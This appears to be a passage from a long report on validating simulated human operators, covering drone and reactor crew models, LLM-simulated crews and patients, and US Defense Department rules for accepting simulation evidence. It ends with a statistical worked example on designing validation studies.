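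Qualified operators can also be scarce. The US Navy needed to show that the MQ-4C Triton, a large surveillance drone flown from a control station, could keep clear of other aircraft. Vandrovec, Lutz and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Operator Performance through Task-Oriented Machine Learning*, explain that flying it near real aircraft raised safety concerns and that few of its operators were free for simulator trials. The paper reports results from 65 trials, far too few to estimate the chance of a collision. The Navy therefore wanted a model of the operator that could run faster than real time.

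Another solution is to make the human test easier to staff. Boring and colleagues also use a simplified reactor simulator that students can learn quickly, and they cite research in which students performed on it similarly to professional operators on more realistic simulators. Using students makes larger samples practical, but not thousands of runs of every scenario.

### Ways of modelling an operator

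A task-based human performance model divides a job into steps and specifies how long each step takes, how it can go wrong and what the operator does next. The imaginary pilot in the TCAS safety calculations, who always obeys after five seconds, is about as simple as these models get. HUNTER, the virtual nuclear operator that Boring and colleagues developed, is much more elaborate. It works through a plant's written procedures on a simulator, and under stress it may speed up, slow down or skip steps. Boring and colleagues report that it reproduces operators' performance well in various scenarios, but don't say how closely. They acknowledge that the approach may not suit jobs with fewer written procedures.

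The record of earlier task-based models is poor, or at least poorly documented. *Validation and Calibration of Human Performance Models to Support Simulation-Based Acquisition* (Glenn, Neville and colleagues, 2004) reviews their use in designing military systems since the early 1960s. Typical applications of the early models took at least a person-year of work, and their accuracy was "indeterminate and possibly erratic". When a forecast was wrong, it was hard to tell whether the cause was the software, its input data or the skill of the people who built the model. Glenn and colleagues add that validation studies seldom compared a model with cheaper ways of making the same decision. Without that comparison, a study can't show whether the model was worth a year's work, because an experienced operator's guess might be just as accurate.

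The second approach is to record operators at work and fit a model to their actions, as the Navy did for Triton. This captures habits that experts might forget to mention, but it requires enough recordings of the situations that matter.

With a language model, the developer describes a role and a situation in words, and the model writes what that person says and does. This is quick to set up because it requires no task breakdown or recordings. However, the model probably learned more from its training text about what operators should do than about what they actually do under difficult conditions.

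### The Navy's drone operator

The Navy's first model of a Triton operator was a set of if-then rules for what an operator should do. Real operators had approved the rules, but the model made the whole system look safer than it was. Vandrovec and colleagues replaced it with a model based on what operators did in a realistic simulator.

The team recorded operators' eye movements, speech and commands as other aircraft approached. Analysts then divided each recording into tasks, such as noticing an aircraft, judging whether it was a threat and choosing a manoeuvre. For each task, the model had to predict what the operator would do and how long it would take. The trials produced only seven near misses, so the team used experts' rules for part of the threat judgement. They also adjusted some settings by hand to make the model's overall behaviour fit the trials.

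The finished model came very close to the operators' overall results. It broke the most demanding of three separation limits in 38 per cent of runs, compared with 42 per cent for the operators. Both broke the next limit in 5 per cent of runs and never broke the last one.

However, the operators had flown these same 29 encounters in the trials, so the comparison shows that the model could reproduce its source data but not that it could forecast new encounters. The human figures are also imprecise because they come from only 65 trials. The true rate behind the 42 per cent could be anywhere from about 30 to 54 per cent. Neither the operators nor the model had a near collision, the event the Navy most needed to predict. Zero near collisions in 65 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 22.

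An early version of the model did much worse on individual tasks. Its answers on whether an approaching aircraft mattered differed from the operators' by 8 to 86 per cent, depending on the type of encounter. The team had planned to validate the model task by task, but under time pressure they switched to comparing overall results. That is risky because errors can cancel out. A model that identifies too many threats but produces too weak a response to each one could still have the right overall rate of lost separation. If the Navy then bought a display that made threats easier to judge, the two errors might no longer cancel, making the forecast for that display wrong.

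### Simulated crews at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

*TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate the control-room crews in two nuclear accidents. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the crew misread the state of the reactor for about 138 minutes. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators carried on with a dangerous test under pressure from a senior engineer.

Each simulated crew had three members, all played by the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Their instructions described the knowledge, rank and typical behaviour under stress of three people present at the real accident. In each round, the software reported what the plant had done at that point in the accident, and the crew members responded in turn. DeepSeek-V3.2 then scored the whole conversation on five measures, including how long the crew took to reach a correct diagnosis and how far its members suppressed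 doubts.

Xiao and colleagues set criteria for each accident from the historical record, such as a delay of 100 to 170 minutes at Three Mile Island, and a run passed only if it met all of them. Ten of 23 usable runs for Three Mile Island passed (43.5 per cent), as did ten of 19 for Chernobyl (52.6 per cent). The average delay in the passing Three Mile Island runs was 134.8 minutes, 2.3 per cent less than the real delay.

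This result is less impressive as a forecast because the simulated crews did not reach it on their own. DeepSeek-V3.2 also acted as a moderator, which checked after each round whether every crew member was behaving consistently with the history of the accident at that stage and sent a private correction to any who was not. In pilot runs without the moderator, the crews found the right diagnosis or began recovering much earlier than the real ones had. In the Three Mile Island runs, the moderator most often corrected crew members for being too rational, and it made most of those corrections in rounds 9 to 12, roughly 80 to 120 minutes into the accident. The crews then reached the diagnosis at 130 to 140 minutes in every usable run.

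Xiao and colleagues describe the delay as emerging from the crew's interaction, and regard the moderator as standing in for the social pressures in a real control room. Simulating those pressures is a reasonable design aim, but the moderator's corrections, unlike real social pressure, depended on knowing how the accident would turn out. The test cases were therefore not independent of the model. The language model's training data probably also included accounts of both accidents, which are among the most thoroughly documented in the industry.

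The 138-minute delay also comes from one crew. Other crews might have found the fault in 20 minutes or in four hours, so the narrow spread of simulated delays could be unrealistic. Every run that failed did so only on the share of incorrect procedures, which ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Xiao and colleagues blame the automated scoring for this and treat the pass rates as underestimates. They may be right, but the same scoring also produced the favourable results, such as total suppression of doubts in all 42 runs.

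The pilot runs are more informative than the final ones because nobody steered the simulated crews towards the known outcome, and in those runs the crews performed too well. A fairer test would have no moderator, use a training exercise too recent for the language model to have read about, and compare the simulated crews with many real ones.

### Simulated rescue teams

*Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues, 2025) compares simulated teams with data from many real ones. Its system, VirT-Lab, lets a user describe a team and a building in ordinary language and then watch simulated people work there. The real data came from an experiment in ASIST, a DARPA programme, in which teams of three rescued victims in the video game Minecraft. A medic stabilised the critically injured, an engineer cleared blocked paths and a transporter carried victims to hospital.

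The researchers ran 20 simulations of this mission. They told half the simulated teams to have high trust in each other and half to have low trust. The simulated rescuers then answered a survey, adapted from the one the real participants had completed, about communication, coordination, trust, leadership, confidence in the team and teamwork in general.

The simulated teams gave lower ratings than the real ones on all six qualities. The gaps were largest for coordination and leadership and smallest for trust, but trust was the only quality the researchers had set themselves. *VIRT-LAB* (Almutairi, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), a shorter report on the same comparison, describes the closest match as trust in navigation directions, so it isn't clear which kind of trust matched best. The researchers also converted the real participants' ratings from different scales, which may account for part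 of the gaps.

This comparison was not independent either, because Almutairi and colleagues based the simulated rescuers on the real participants' average traits and outcomes. That information should have made a match easier, so the poor agreement is strong evidence against using the ratings as forecasts. It provides little evidence about performance, however, because the researchers compared the teams' ratings of themselves rather than the number of victims they rescued.

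VirT-Lab offered little speed advantage. A run with five simulated rescuers on the most complex map took 12 hours on average. The researchers conclude that VirT-Lab can be used to try out ideas but doesn't replace experiments with people.

### Simulated patients

The clearest test of simulated users comes from a study of medical advice, which compares a system tested alone, with real people and with simulated people on the same tasks. However, the study involves no vehicles or machinery, and its participants were members of the public rather than trained operators.

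In the Oxford-led study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to name possible underlying conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

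When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the language models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 per cent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2 per cent of the time. They were no better than the comparison group at choosing what to do, and significantly worse at naming conditions.

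Much of the loss happened during the conversations. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of cases, but people often failed to include it in their answer. They had to choose from an average of 2.2 suggestions, only about a third of which were correct.

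Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients got better results than the real ones, and their results varied less. Across medical problems and models, their scores were only weakly correlated with those of real people. A developer who relied on the simulated patients would have greatly overestimated how well the product worked and had little idea which medical problems would cause trouble.

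The study can't show whether simulated patients would have picked the best of the three products, because real people did about equally badly with all of them. The language models also date from 2024. Newer ones may ask patients better questions and imitate a confused patient more accurately, but a developer would need to test that imitation against real people before relying on it.

*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (Balog and Zhai, 2024), a book on simulating people who use search engines and chatbots, warns that language models can produce unrealistic "superusers" who know too much and respond too perfectly. The Navy's if-then rules and the unmoderated reactor crews were also too competent. Overestimating operators' competence is dangerous in a safety test because it hides the failures the test is supposed to find.

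### Looking human, matching averages and ranking designs

Developers may call a simulated operator realistic because its behaviour looks human, because its average results match people's, or because tests with it rank designs in the same order as tests with people. Balog and Zhai describe ways to check each. For example, researchers can test whether a simulated user looks human by showing judges two conversations and asking which one involved a bot. Balog and Zhai consider the ranking most important for someone choosing between systems.

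How human a simulated operator seems is a poor guide to how well it reproduces or predicts human performance. Judges mostly see what the simulated operator says, and language models are good at producing convincing speech. A simulated reactor crew could argue and hesitate like a real one and still find the fault an hour earlier than a real crew would. A table of response times might forecast a pilot's reactions well without seeming human at all.

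Even if a computer model matches human operators on average, it may still rank designs in the wrong order. Suppose the company with the self-driving delivery vans tests two screens, one with a flashing map and the other with written warnings. The figures are invented and show the share of faults that operators notice in time.

| | Flashing map | Written warnings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real operators | 80% | 60% | 70% |
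| Model 1 | 65% | 75% | 70% |
| Model 2 | 95% | 85% | 90% |

Model 1's average is exactly right, but its results favor the wrong screen, perhaps because it is a language model that processes every warning instantly. Model 2 has relative but not absolute validity, because its results favor the right screen even though they greatly overestimate performance.

VirT-Lab shows how a ranking could go wrong. In a simplified version of the rescue mission, where every simulated rescuer had the same job, teams took an average of 731 steps when they could talk to each other and 718 when they couldn't. With only three runs of each, that difference is too small to be meaningful. Almutairi and colleagues attribute the result to the simplicity of the task. A real medic, engineer and transporter depend on each other, so they would probably benefit more from talking. Someone who used the simulation to decide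 whether to buy rescuers better radios might miss that benefit.

One way to check a simulated user's rankings is to test it on pairs of systems where the better system is already known, and count how often it gets better results with that system. Balog and Zhai describe this method for search engines. It costs much less than a new experiment with people, but a simulated user that passes the test with old designs may still fail with a new design that changes how people work.

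### Models as a first filter

The best use for a model is to decide what to test with people. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should put more effort into measuring how well people and AI systems work together, and propose three levels of testing:

1. Test the AI system alone to check its basic abilities. This is fast and cheap.
2. Test it with substitutes for human users, such as simulated people, to improve the design quickly.
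3. Test it with real people before making important decisions about releasing it.

The third level is needed only for systems close to release and for new fields where nobody yet knows how well people and AI perform together. This would save a lot of money if most weak designs failed at the first two levels. Boring and colleagues propose something similar for nuclear plants. Their virtual operator would run through thousands of variations and flag those that cause errors, and human crews would then try the flagged ones. The researchers still call tests with people the "gold standard".

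This arrangement is weak because people check the problems a model finds but not the ones it misses. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scenarios would defeat most human crews. The model flags 40 scenarios, and human tests confirm that 20 of them are real problems. Half of the tests therefore find a problem, compared with one in twenty if the scenarios had been chosen at random. But 30 dangerous scenarios remain among the 960 that the model passed. If the testers also tried 40 of those 960 at random, they would have a 73 per cent chance of finding at least one dangerous scenario and learning that the model misses some.

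Running a model a million times will reduce the effect of chance, but if the simulated operator is too alert, the result will be precise but wrong. This is a problem when the model is used as final evidence. Kulveit and colleagues expect current language models to underrepresent fatigue, emotion, mental biases and the variety of real users, so they recommend using simulated people for screening but not as a substitute for the final test. Balog and Zhai add that updating a language model may change how it behaves, in which case earlier validation no longer applies.

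For the rarest dangers, there may be no alternative to a model. Nobody can arrange enough near collisions between drones and airliners to measure how operators respond, and without a model the Navy would have only expert opinion. But the Navy could still have tested the model on encounters not used to build it, and checked separately how well it predicted whether operators notice an aircraft, how they judge the threat and which way they turn. Evaluators can also use human trials to correct a model's errors statistically, as long as the trials include the kinds of situation in which the model goes wrong.

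## How the US Department of Defense decides when to accept simulation evidence

The Navy used a computer model of Triton's operators partly because flying the drone near real aircraft was risky. Armed forces often have good reasons to simulate a test, but US law limits how much simulated results can count when the Department of Defense decides whether to buy a weapon in large numbers. In its guidance, the department also tells testers to compare a simulation with live results before relying on it.

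### The legal rule

Engineers use developmental testing to find and fix problems while they build a system. Operational testing examines whether typical troops can use the system effectively in realistic combat conditions. Section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires a major weapons programme to complete operational testing before it goes beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batches. An assessment based exclusively on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents does not count as operational testing. The law makes no exception for simulators with real pilots or soldiers in them, so a human-in-the-loop evaluation in a simulator can't meet the requirement on its own.

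The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a civilian who reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress, must approve the test plans in writing. After the test, the Director reports whether it was adequate and whether it confirmed that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The manufacturer's employees can't help run the test unless the department plans for them to help operate or support the system in combat. This rule would probably have excluded the two OFFSET commanders, who had spent four years helping to develop their swarm.

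In *Statistical Methods Development Work for M&S Validation* (Institute for Defense Analyses, 2023), Miller interprets the law as requiring live data. The law does not specify how much. An evaluation with a thousand simulated missions and five live ones would not be "exclusively" simulation, so the amount required depends largely on what the Director considers adequate.

The rule applies only to major programmes, and it restricts production more tightly than use. The department can send a weapon into service before the Director has reported on it, but the Director must then report as soon as practicable.

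### Accrediting a simulator for one purpose

Verification means checking that a simulation does what its designers specified. Validation means determining how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use. Accreditation is an official decision that the simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose. Boeing's simulator could have passed verification, because it moved the stabilizer as the engineers intended, but it would have failed validation as a test of how crews respond to a faulty sensor.

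According to McGinnity (2016), in *The Importance of M&S in Operational Testing*, a briefing from the same institute, a military service's operational test agency accredits the simulation, and the Director must then approve its use in an operational evaluation. Suppose the Air Force wants to forecast how quickly a fighter pilot can redirect two drones when a target moves. The process might go like this:

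1. Testers state the question, the conditions (two drones, clear weather, working radios) and the accuracy they need, such as an average within two seconds of the live one.
2. Engineers verify that the simulated drones and radios behave as specified.
3. Pilots fly the same missions in the simulator and with real drones, and analysts compare the times.
4. If the times are close enough, the test agency accredits the simulator for this question, and the Director decides whether to accept it.

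This accreditation would not cover other questions, such as how often pilots send a drone after the wrong target. A simulator the Air Force had accredited for developmental testing would also need a new comparison with operational test data. According to McGinnity, it is a common myth that the first accreditation is enough.

The Air Force might want to forecast how four drones would perform under radio jamming, which it has never tried live. Guidance that the Director's office issued in 2016 treats extrapolation beyond the validated range as dangerous. Testers can leave the simulator out, collect the missing data, or report the result and explain clearly what they have not validated. The last option is the cheapest but probably the weakest, because a busy official may remember only the forecast. Extrapolation is especially risky with human operators, since a pilot who manages two drones comfortably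 might stop watching the radar when given four.

Testers still need simulation to answer some questions. McGinnity gives the example of a laser jammer that protects helicopters from heat-seeking missiles, which can't be tested by firing live missiles at crews. Even a simulation with limited accuracy can help testers plan. The Navy's torpedo laboratory can't fully reproduce ocean conditions, but testers use it to find out which of dozens of factors matter most and then design the sea trials around them.

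Programmes have not always followed the guidance. When Congress passed the defence act for fiscal 2019, its negotiators were concerned that some programmes were using models "in lieu of real world testing" without having verified, validated or accredited them. Wifcon, a website about government contracting, reproduces their statement.

### Comparing simulated and live results

One of McGinnity's illustrations shows how a comparison can go wrong. Each row is a different test condition.

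| Live result | Simulated result | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 12 | 15 | −3 |
| 6 | 12 | −6 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 |

Every prediction from the simulation is wrong by at least 3, and the correlation between the two columns is zero. Because both columns contain the same four numbers, the average difference is zero and comparing the overall distributions wouldn't reveal the errors either. Eriksson and colleagues' sorted take-over times had the same weakness.

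McGinnity prefers to combine live and simulated results in one statistical model, which estimates whether the gap between them changes with the conditions. For example, a simulator might match live results by day but not at night. The drawback is that the method assumes the simulator is right until the data show otherwise. If a simulator predicts that 80 per cent of missions will succeed and the true figure is 60 per cent, a standard one-sided test would miss the error about 63 per cent of the time with ten live missions and about 13 per cent of the time with 40. A programme could therefore make its simulator easier to accept by doing less live testing, unless the Director insists on enough missions to detect an error that matters.

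Miller recommends spreading simulated runs across the whole range of conditions rather than repeating a few. Analysts then fit a simpler formula, called a metamodel, to the results. They can use it to find implausible predictions and see where live tests would be most useful, but Miller stresses that validation always requires live data.

This advice suits computer models better than simulators with people in them. Miller's worked example uses 300 runs to study a simulated paper aeroplane with only three varying factors. If each run were a half-hour mission with a pilot, 300 runs would take 150 hours, and the pilots would get better at the task as they went.

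McGinnity also lists several common pitfalls:

- averaging validation results across conditions, which hides where the simulation fails
- assuming that events are independent when they are not
- using a simulation outside the range in which testers validated it
- building or validating it with data from typical conditions only, or with specified performance when measurements of actual performance are available

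The old TCAS response model, with its perfectly obedient pilot, is an example of the last mistake.

The 2016 guidance requires a rigorous comparison with live data before accreditation, so expert approval alone is not enough. McGinnity includes such approval, called face validity, among the usual validation techniques. Operators approved the Navy's first Triton model, but it was still too optimistic.

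### Guidance for autonomous systems

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) identifies the lack of an operator in continuous control as a key challenge. In an ordinary aircraft, designers can leave some unforeseen problems to the pilot. When the machine acts independently, responsibility for safety shifts from the user towards the designers, developers and testers.

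But people still work with these machines, and the guidebook describes the department's models and measures of human-autonomy teams as "not yet comprehensive or mature". That fairly describes the evidence on awareness, workload and trust. A tester could therefore validate the simulated aircraft carefully and still have no good way to score the team.

The guidebook recommends collecting evidence throughout a system's life, from early simulation, through developmental and operational tests, to testing after the military has accepted the system. Some tests combine real aircraft, people in simulators and computer-generated forces. Testers can then present the results in an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is safe or effective enough for its purpose.

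This approach makes sense for software that changes every few months, because a single test soon goes out of date. But many pieces of evidence can share the same mistake. For example, if every simulation leaves out the same alarm, adding more will make the argument look stronger without improving it.

The guidebook is advisory, and it excludes automation of tasks in human-operated systems. It apparently would not cover software like MCAS, even though MCAS's safety depended heavily on how pilots responded.

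### A smaller test office

In December 2024, the Director's office issued manuals on validating simulations and on testing AI-enabled systems. In May 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered a large cut in the office's staff, which would leave fewer people to apply them. He argued in the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that redundant and non-essential work was slowing the delivery of weapons to troops.

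The office had 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, for several reasons.

On 12 November 2026, the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* still contained the rule against relying exclusively on simulation. The guidebook still included the department's instruction on verification, validation and accreditation among its policies four months after the cuts.

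Members of Congress who want Hegseth to reverse the cuts quote further GAO findings in a letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The order ended the Institute for Defense Analyses' staff support for the Pentagon's testing office. Officials in the testing office had trouble overseeing programmes for about two months because they had lost access to the institute's central store of test data. GAO found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls".

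This evidence does not prove that the cuts have led the department to accept a bad simulation. But such a mistake would be hard for outsiders to spot, because they need the office's unclassified annual reports to compare test forecasts with later performance. According to the letter, the office had removed all of those reports from its website by the end of July 2026.

### One pilot and one uncrewed fighter

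The Air Force is now testing aircraft that raise all these problems at once. Collaborative Combat Aircraft are large jet-powered drones that can fly alongside crewed fighters. Their possible missions include air combat, ground attack and surveillance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* explains that the drones have to act on brief, general commands because fighter pilots are busy flying, monitoring sensors and deciding when to fire.

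In early October 2026 an F-22 pilot commanded one of these drones, a YFQ-44A, in flight. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" and the drone's software carried them out in manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Its maker, Anduril, had already done hardware-in-the-loop and software-in-the-loop testing, which connects real equipment or code to a simulation and doesn't necessarily involve an operator.

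The flight was live evidence that the pilot's commands could reach the drone and that its software could act on them. A simulator could not establish this, because a real cockpit and radio link can fail in ways nobody thought to simulate. A year earlier, an F-22 pilot had used a tablet to command a different drone, the MQ-20, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025).

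The flight was weak evidence about combat. The pilot had only one drone, so the flight could not show what happens when two drones need attention at once. The combat tasks were simulated, so no enemy was actually trying to kill anyone. One success also gives little information about how often the arrangement would fail.

The choice of operator is another limitation. Two test units, the 412th Test Wing and the 422nd Test and Evaluation Squadron, took part, according to the Taiwanese news report *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A* (曾, 2026). If the pilot came from either unit, he or she probably knew far more about the drone than an ordinary squadron pilot would.

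*First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported in November that several of the drones had flown in formation and practised tactics for fighting beyond visual range. These flights provide evidence about the software's ability to coordinate aircraft, but they do not show whether a pilot can supervise the group while flying a fighter.

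### Four drones at Emerald Flag

At the start of December, two YFQ-44s and two YFQ-42s, a rival design from General Atomics, flew from Nevada to Florida for the Emerald Flag exercise. Trevithick and Altman (2026) describe the exercise in *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* as the first chance to use the drones with crewed fighters in a larger operation. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, of the unit preparing the drones for service, said in September that the exercise would include their first live demonstration of a complete chain of combat tasks. He expected the drones to play a small part in the exercise.

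Emerald Flag could show whether the drones' communications work when many aircraft share the network, and whether crews can fit the drones into a plan that includes other fighters. Problems with either are easy to miss in a simulator with one pilot and one drone. But four drones in one exercise can't provide a reliable failure rate, and the crews know roughly what they are there to practise.

Bartlett also expects the exercise to build trust in the drones, which he considers as valuable as learning whether the radio works. But after a few smooth missions, pilots could come to trust the drones too much, as Patriot crews did with their system after drills. To check for this, testers would have to send pilots some wrong information from a drone and record whether the pilots noticed.

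The exercise would be more useful for validation if the Air Force had first run the same missions in a simulator and recorded its predictions. McGinnity recommends that testers check more often whether a model can predict live results in advance. Without recorded predictions, testers can easily decide afterwards that the simulator was about right.

### Field early or test longer?

The Air Force has already ordered production batches of both drones and wants at least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2032. Its leaders told a 2026 forum of the AIAA, an American aerospace society, that the country could no longer rely on long, linear timelines to acquire weapons. There is a good case for speed, because major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). By then, a careful forecast may describe an enemy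 and a software version that no longer exist.

Ordinary crews also find problems that test teams miss. The U.S. Air Force described an exercise with the YFQ-44A drone in April 2026 as "early operator-driven experimentation". The exercise at least let operators try the drone while its makers could still change it.

However, testing does not seem to be the main cause of delay. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that started on the department's rapid pathway between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. In Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026), Shelby Oakley, who directs this work at GAO, says programmes increasingly use the pathway to develop technology rather than to prototype or field something within five years. Cutting tests would do little to speed up a drone whose software isn't ready.

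The rapid pathway may also let programmes avoid scrutiny. The letter from members of Congress quotes GAO's concern that the military services could be using it to escape operational testing. In February 2026 the Director's office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the pathway.

A simple calculation supports both sides. Suppose a drone has a dangerous fault that appears once in every 1,000 flights. A test programme of 200 flights would have an 18 per cent chance of revealing it. If the Air Force fielded 50 drones and flew each 100 times a year, it could expect to see the fault five times in the first year, or 50 times with 500 drones.

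Early fielding would therefore find a fault that testing would probably miss, but pilots flying beside the drones would bear the risk. A small first batch would give most of the benefit with a tenth of the failures, which is a good reason to keep the legal limit on production before operational testing. For this to work, the Air Force would have to record the failures and be willing to delay the larger order. The Army, for example, had test results on Patriot's errors but did too little with them.

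## How to design a validation study: a worked example

In a validation study with too few operators or missions, a useful test and a useless one can produce the same results.

In this invented example, a mountain rescue service has bought drones that fly search patterns on their own. A crew of two watches the video, decides what deserves a closer look and takes control when necessary. Each crew flies eight searches in a simulator, and its score is the average number of minutes it takes to find the missing person. The service wants to know whether crews that are quick in the simulator are also quick on real mountains.

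### Start with the decision

The service plans to let a crew fly without an instructor if its simulator average is under 25 minutes, so the scores need to separate quick crews from slow ones. The service would need relative validity to choose between two control screens, and absolute validity to promise the police an average search time. A study designed for one of these decisions may be little help with the others.

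*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) proposes a "validation card" on which researchers state the decision a test is meant to inform and the tasks it covers. Viola examined published validations of robot simulators, translation scores and other automated evaluators, and found none that stated the decision in full.

The mission outcome is the time from the drone's arrival to the crew's report of the person's location, recorded as 60 minutes if the search takes longer. A search doesn't count if the person was never in the area. That can be a matter of judgement, so two assessors decide from recordings, without knowing the simulator scores. An assessor who knew that a crew had scored well might be too ready to exclude its slow searches. Dispatchers shouldn't know the scores either, because they might send the crews with the best scores to the hardest searches, which would make those crews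 look slow.

Before the first real search, analysts write down a forecast for each crew, the rules for excluding searches and the results that would count against the simulator. They give a copy to someone outside the project. Viola took a similar precaution by fixing hypotheses before reading the evaluators' scores. Of the 20 predictions that did not follow closely from the mathematics, six failed. (Viola's files had no public time stamp, so readers have to trust the author about the order of events.)

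### What twelve crews can show

Suppose 12 crews take part, and their simulator and real search times correlate at 0.5. A standard way to calculate the 95 per cent confidence interval has four steps:

1. Convert the correlation *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)), which gives 0.549.
2. Calculate the standard error, 1/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of crews. Here it is 1/3.
3. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, which gives −0.104 and 1.203.
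4. Convert both back with *r* = (e²ᶻ − 1) / (e²ᶻ + 1).

The interval runs from −0.10 to 0.83, so the simulator could predict crews' performance very well or not at all. With 30 crews, the same correlation would have an interval of 0.17 to 0.73, and with 100 crews, 0.34 to 0.63. The service needs about 30 crews for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

### Why the measured correlation may be too low

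Luck affects search times. A crew may happen to look at the right gully first, or the person may be wearing a bright jacket. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that comes from lasting differences between crews. Unreliable measures weaken a correlation as follows:

Expected correlation = true correlation × √(simulator reliability × field reliability)

If the true correlation is 0.6 and the scores have reliabilities of 0.7 in the simulator and 0.5 in the field, the expected observed correlation is only 0.6 × √(0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.35.

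More real searches per crew would make the measure of mission performance more reliable. If one search has a reliability of 0.3, the average of *k* searches has a reliability of 0.3*k* / (1 + 0.3(*k* − 1)). That is about 0.5 for two or three searches and 0.81 for ten. Increasing the number of searches per crew from two or three to ten would raise the expected correlation from 0.35 to 0.45.

Analysts can also reverse the formula to correct for unreliability, but they should do so only for the field measure. Luck on real searches isn't a flaw in the simulator, so it is fair to divide 0.35 by √0.5, which gives 0.50. They shouldn't correct for luck in the simulator, because the service will have to make its decisions using those imperfect scores. The correction also widens the confidence interval, so it can't make up for having too few crews.

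Selection weakens the correlation further. If the service lets only the faster half of its crews fly, their simulator scores will be less varied. With bell-shaped scores, the standard deviation among the faster half is 0.60 of the standard deviation among all crews. Calling that ratio *u*, the expected correlation becomes:

*ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²)

For *r* = 0.35 and *u* = 0.60, the result is about 0.22. The simulator is as good as before, but the data exclude the crews it would have rejected.

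This formula can also be reversed, but it is easy to misuse. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that earlier reviews of hiring tests had systematically overcorrected for selection. They conclude that the tests are still useful but predict job performance considerably less well than previously thought.

It is better to avoid selection by letting every crew fly during the study, whatever its score. To protect the missing people, the service could put an instructor with each crew and record 60 minutes whenever the instructor has to step in. Assigning instructors only to the slow crews would show everyone which crews had scored badly.

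### Crews and scenarios are both samples

Suppose the service also wants to estimate the average search time across all its crews, including those not in the study. It has 60 real searches, ten from each of six crews. Searches by the same crew tend to have similar results, so 60 searches contain less information than 60 flown by 60 different crews. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent results they are worth:

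Effective sample size = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *N* is the number of searches, *m* is the number per crew and ρ is the within-crew correlation, which measures how similar one crew's results are to each other. If ρ is 0.3, the 60 searches provide as much information as 60/3.7, or about 16, independent searches.

| Crews | Searches each | Total searches | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 60 | 16 |
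| 12 | 5 | 60 | 27 |
| 30 | 2 | 60 | 46 |
| 6 | 100 | 600 | 20 |

Flying 600 searches with the same six crews adds less information than spreading the original 60 searches over 12 crews. *Model validation in machine learning* recommends judging a study's size mainly by the number of people, partly because researchers rarely know ρ precisely.

This 0.3 is also the reliability of one search, given above. When a crew's searches are more alike, each one is a better measure of how good that crew is, but further searches by the same crew add less information about crews in general. A study that ranks crews therefore needs several searches from each, while a study that estimates the average across crews needs as many crews as possible.

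The same reasoning applies to scenarios. The eight simulated searches are only a few of the thousands the service could have built, and another eight might be easier. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* describes the mistake of ignoring this kind of variation in brain-scanning experiments. Most researchers would object to a study that compared five people with five others, but many accept one that compares five pictures with five others.

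Suppose every crew flies every simulated scenario. The variance of the overall average is then:

crew variance / crews + scenario variance / scenarios + remaining variance / (crews × scenarios)

Suppose the times of single searches have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, so their variance is 400. Differences between crews account for 120 of this, differences between scenarios for another 120, and everything else for 160.

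| Crews | Scenarios | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 6.6 minutes |
| 24 | 4 | 6.1 minutes |
| 12 | 8 | 5.2 minutes |

Doubling the number of crews barely reduces the error when there are only four scenarios. An analysis that ignored the variation between scenarios would underestimate that error. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* explains the usual remedy, a mixed-effects model that treats both people and test items as random samples from larger groups.

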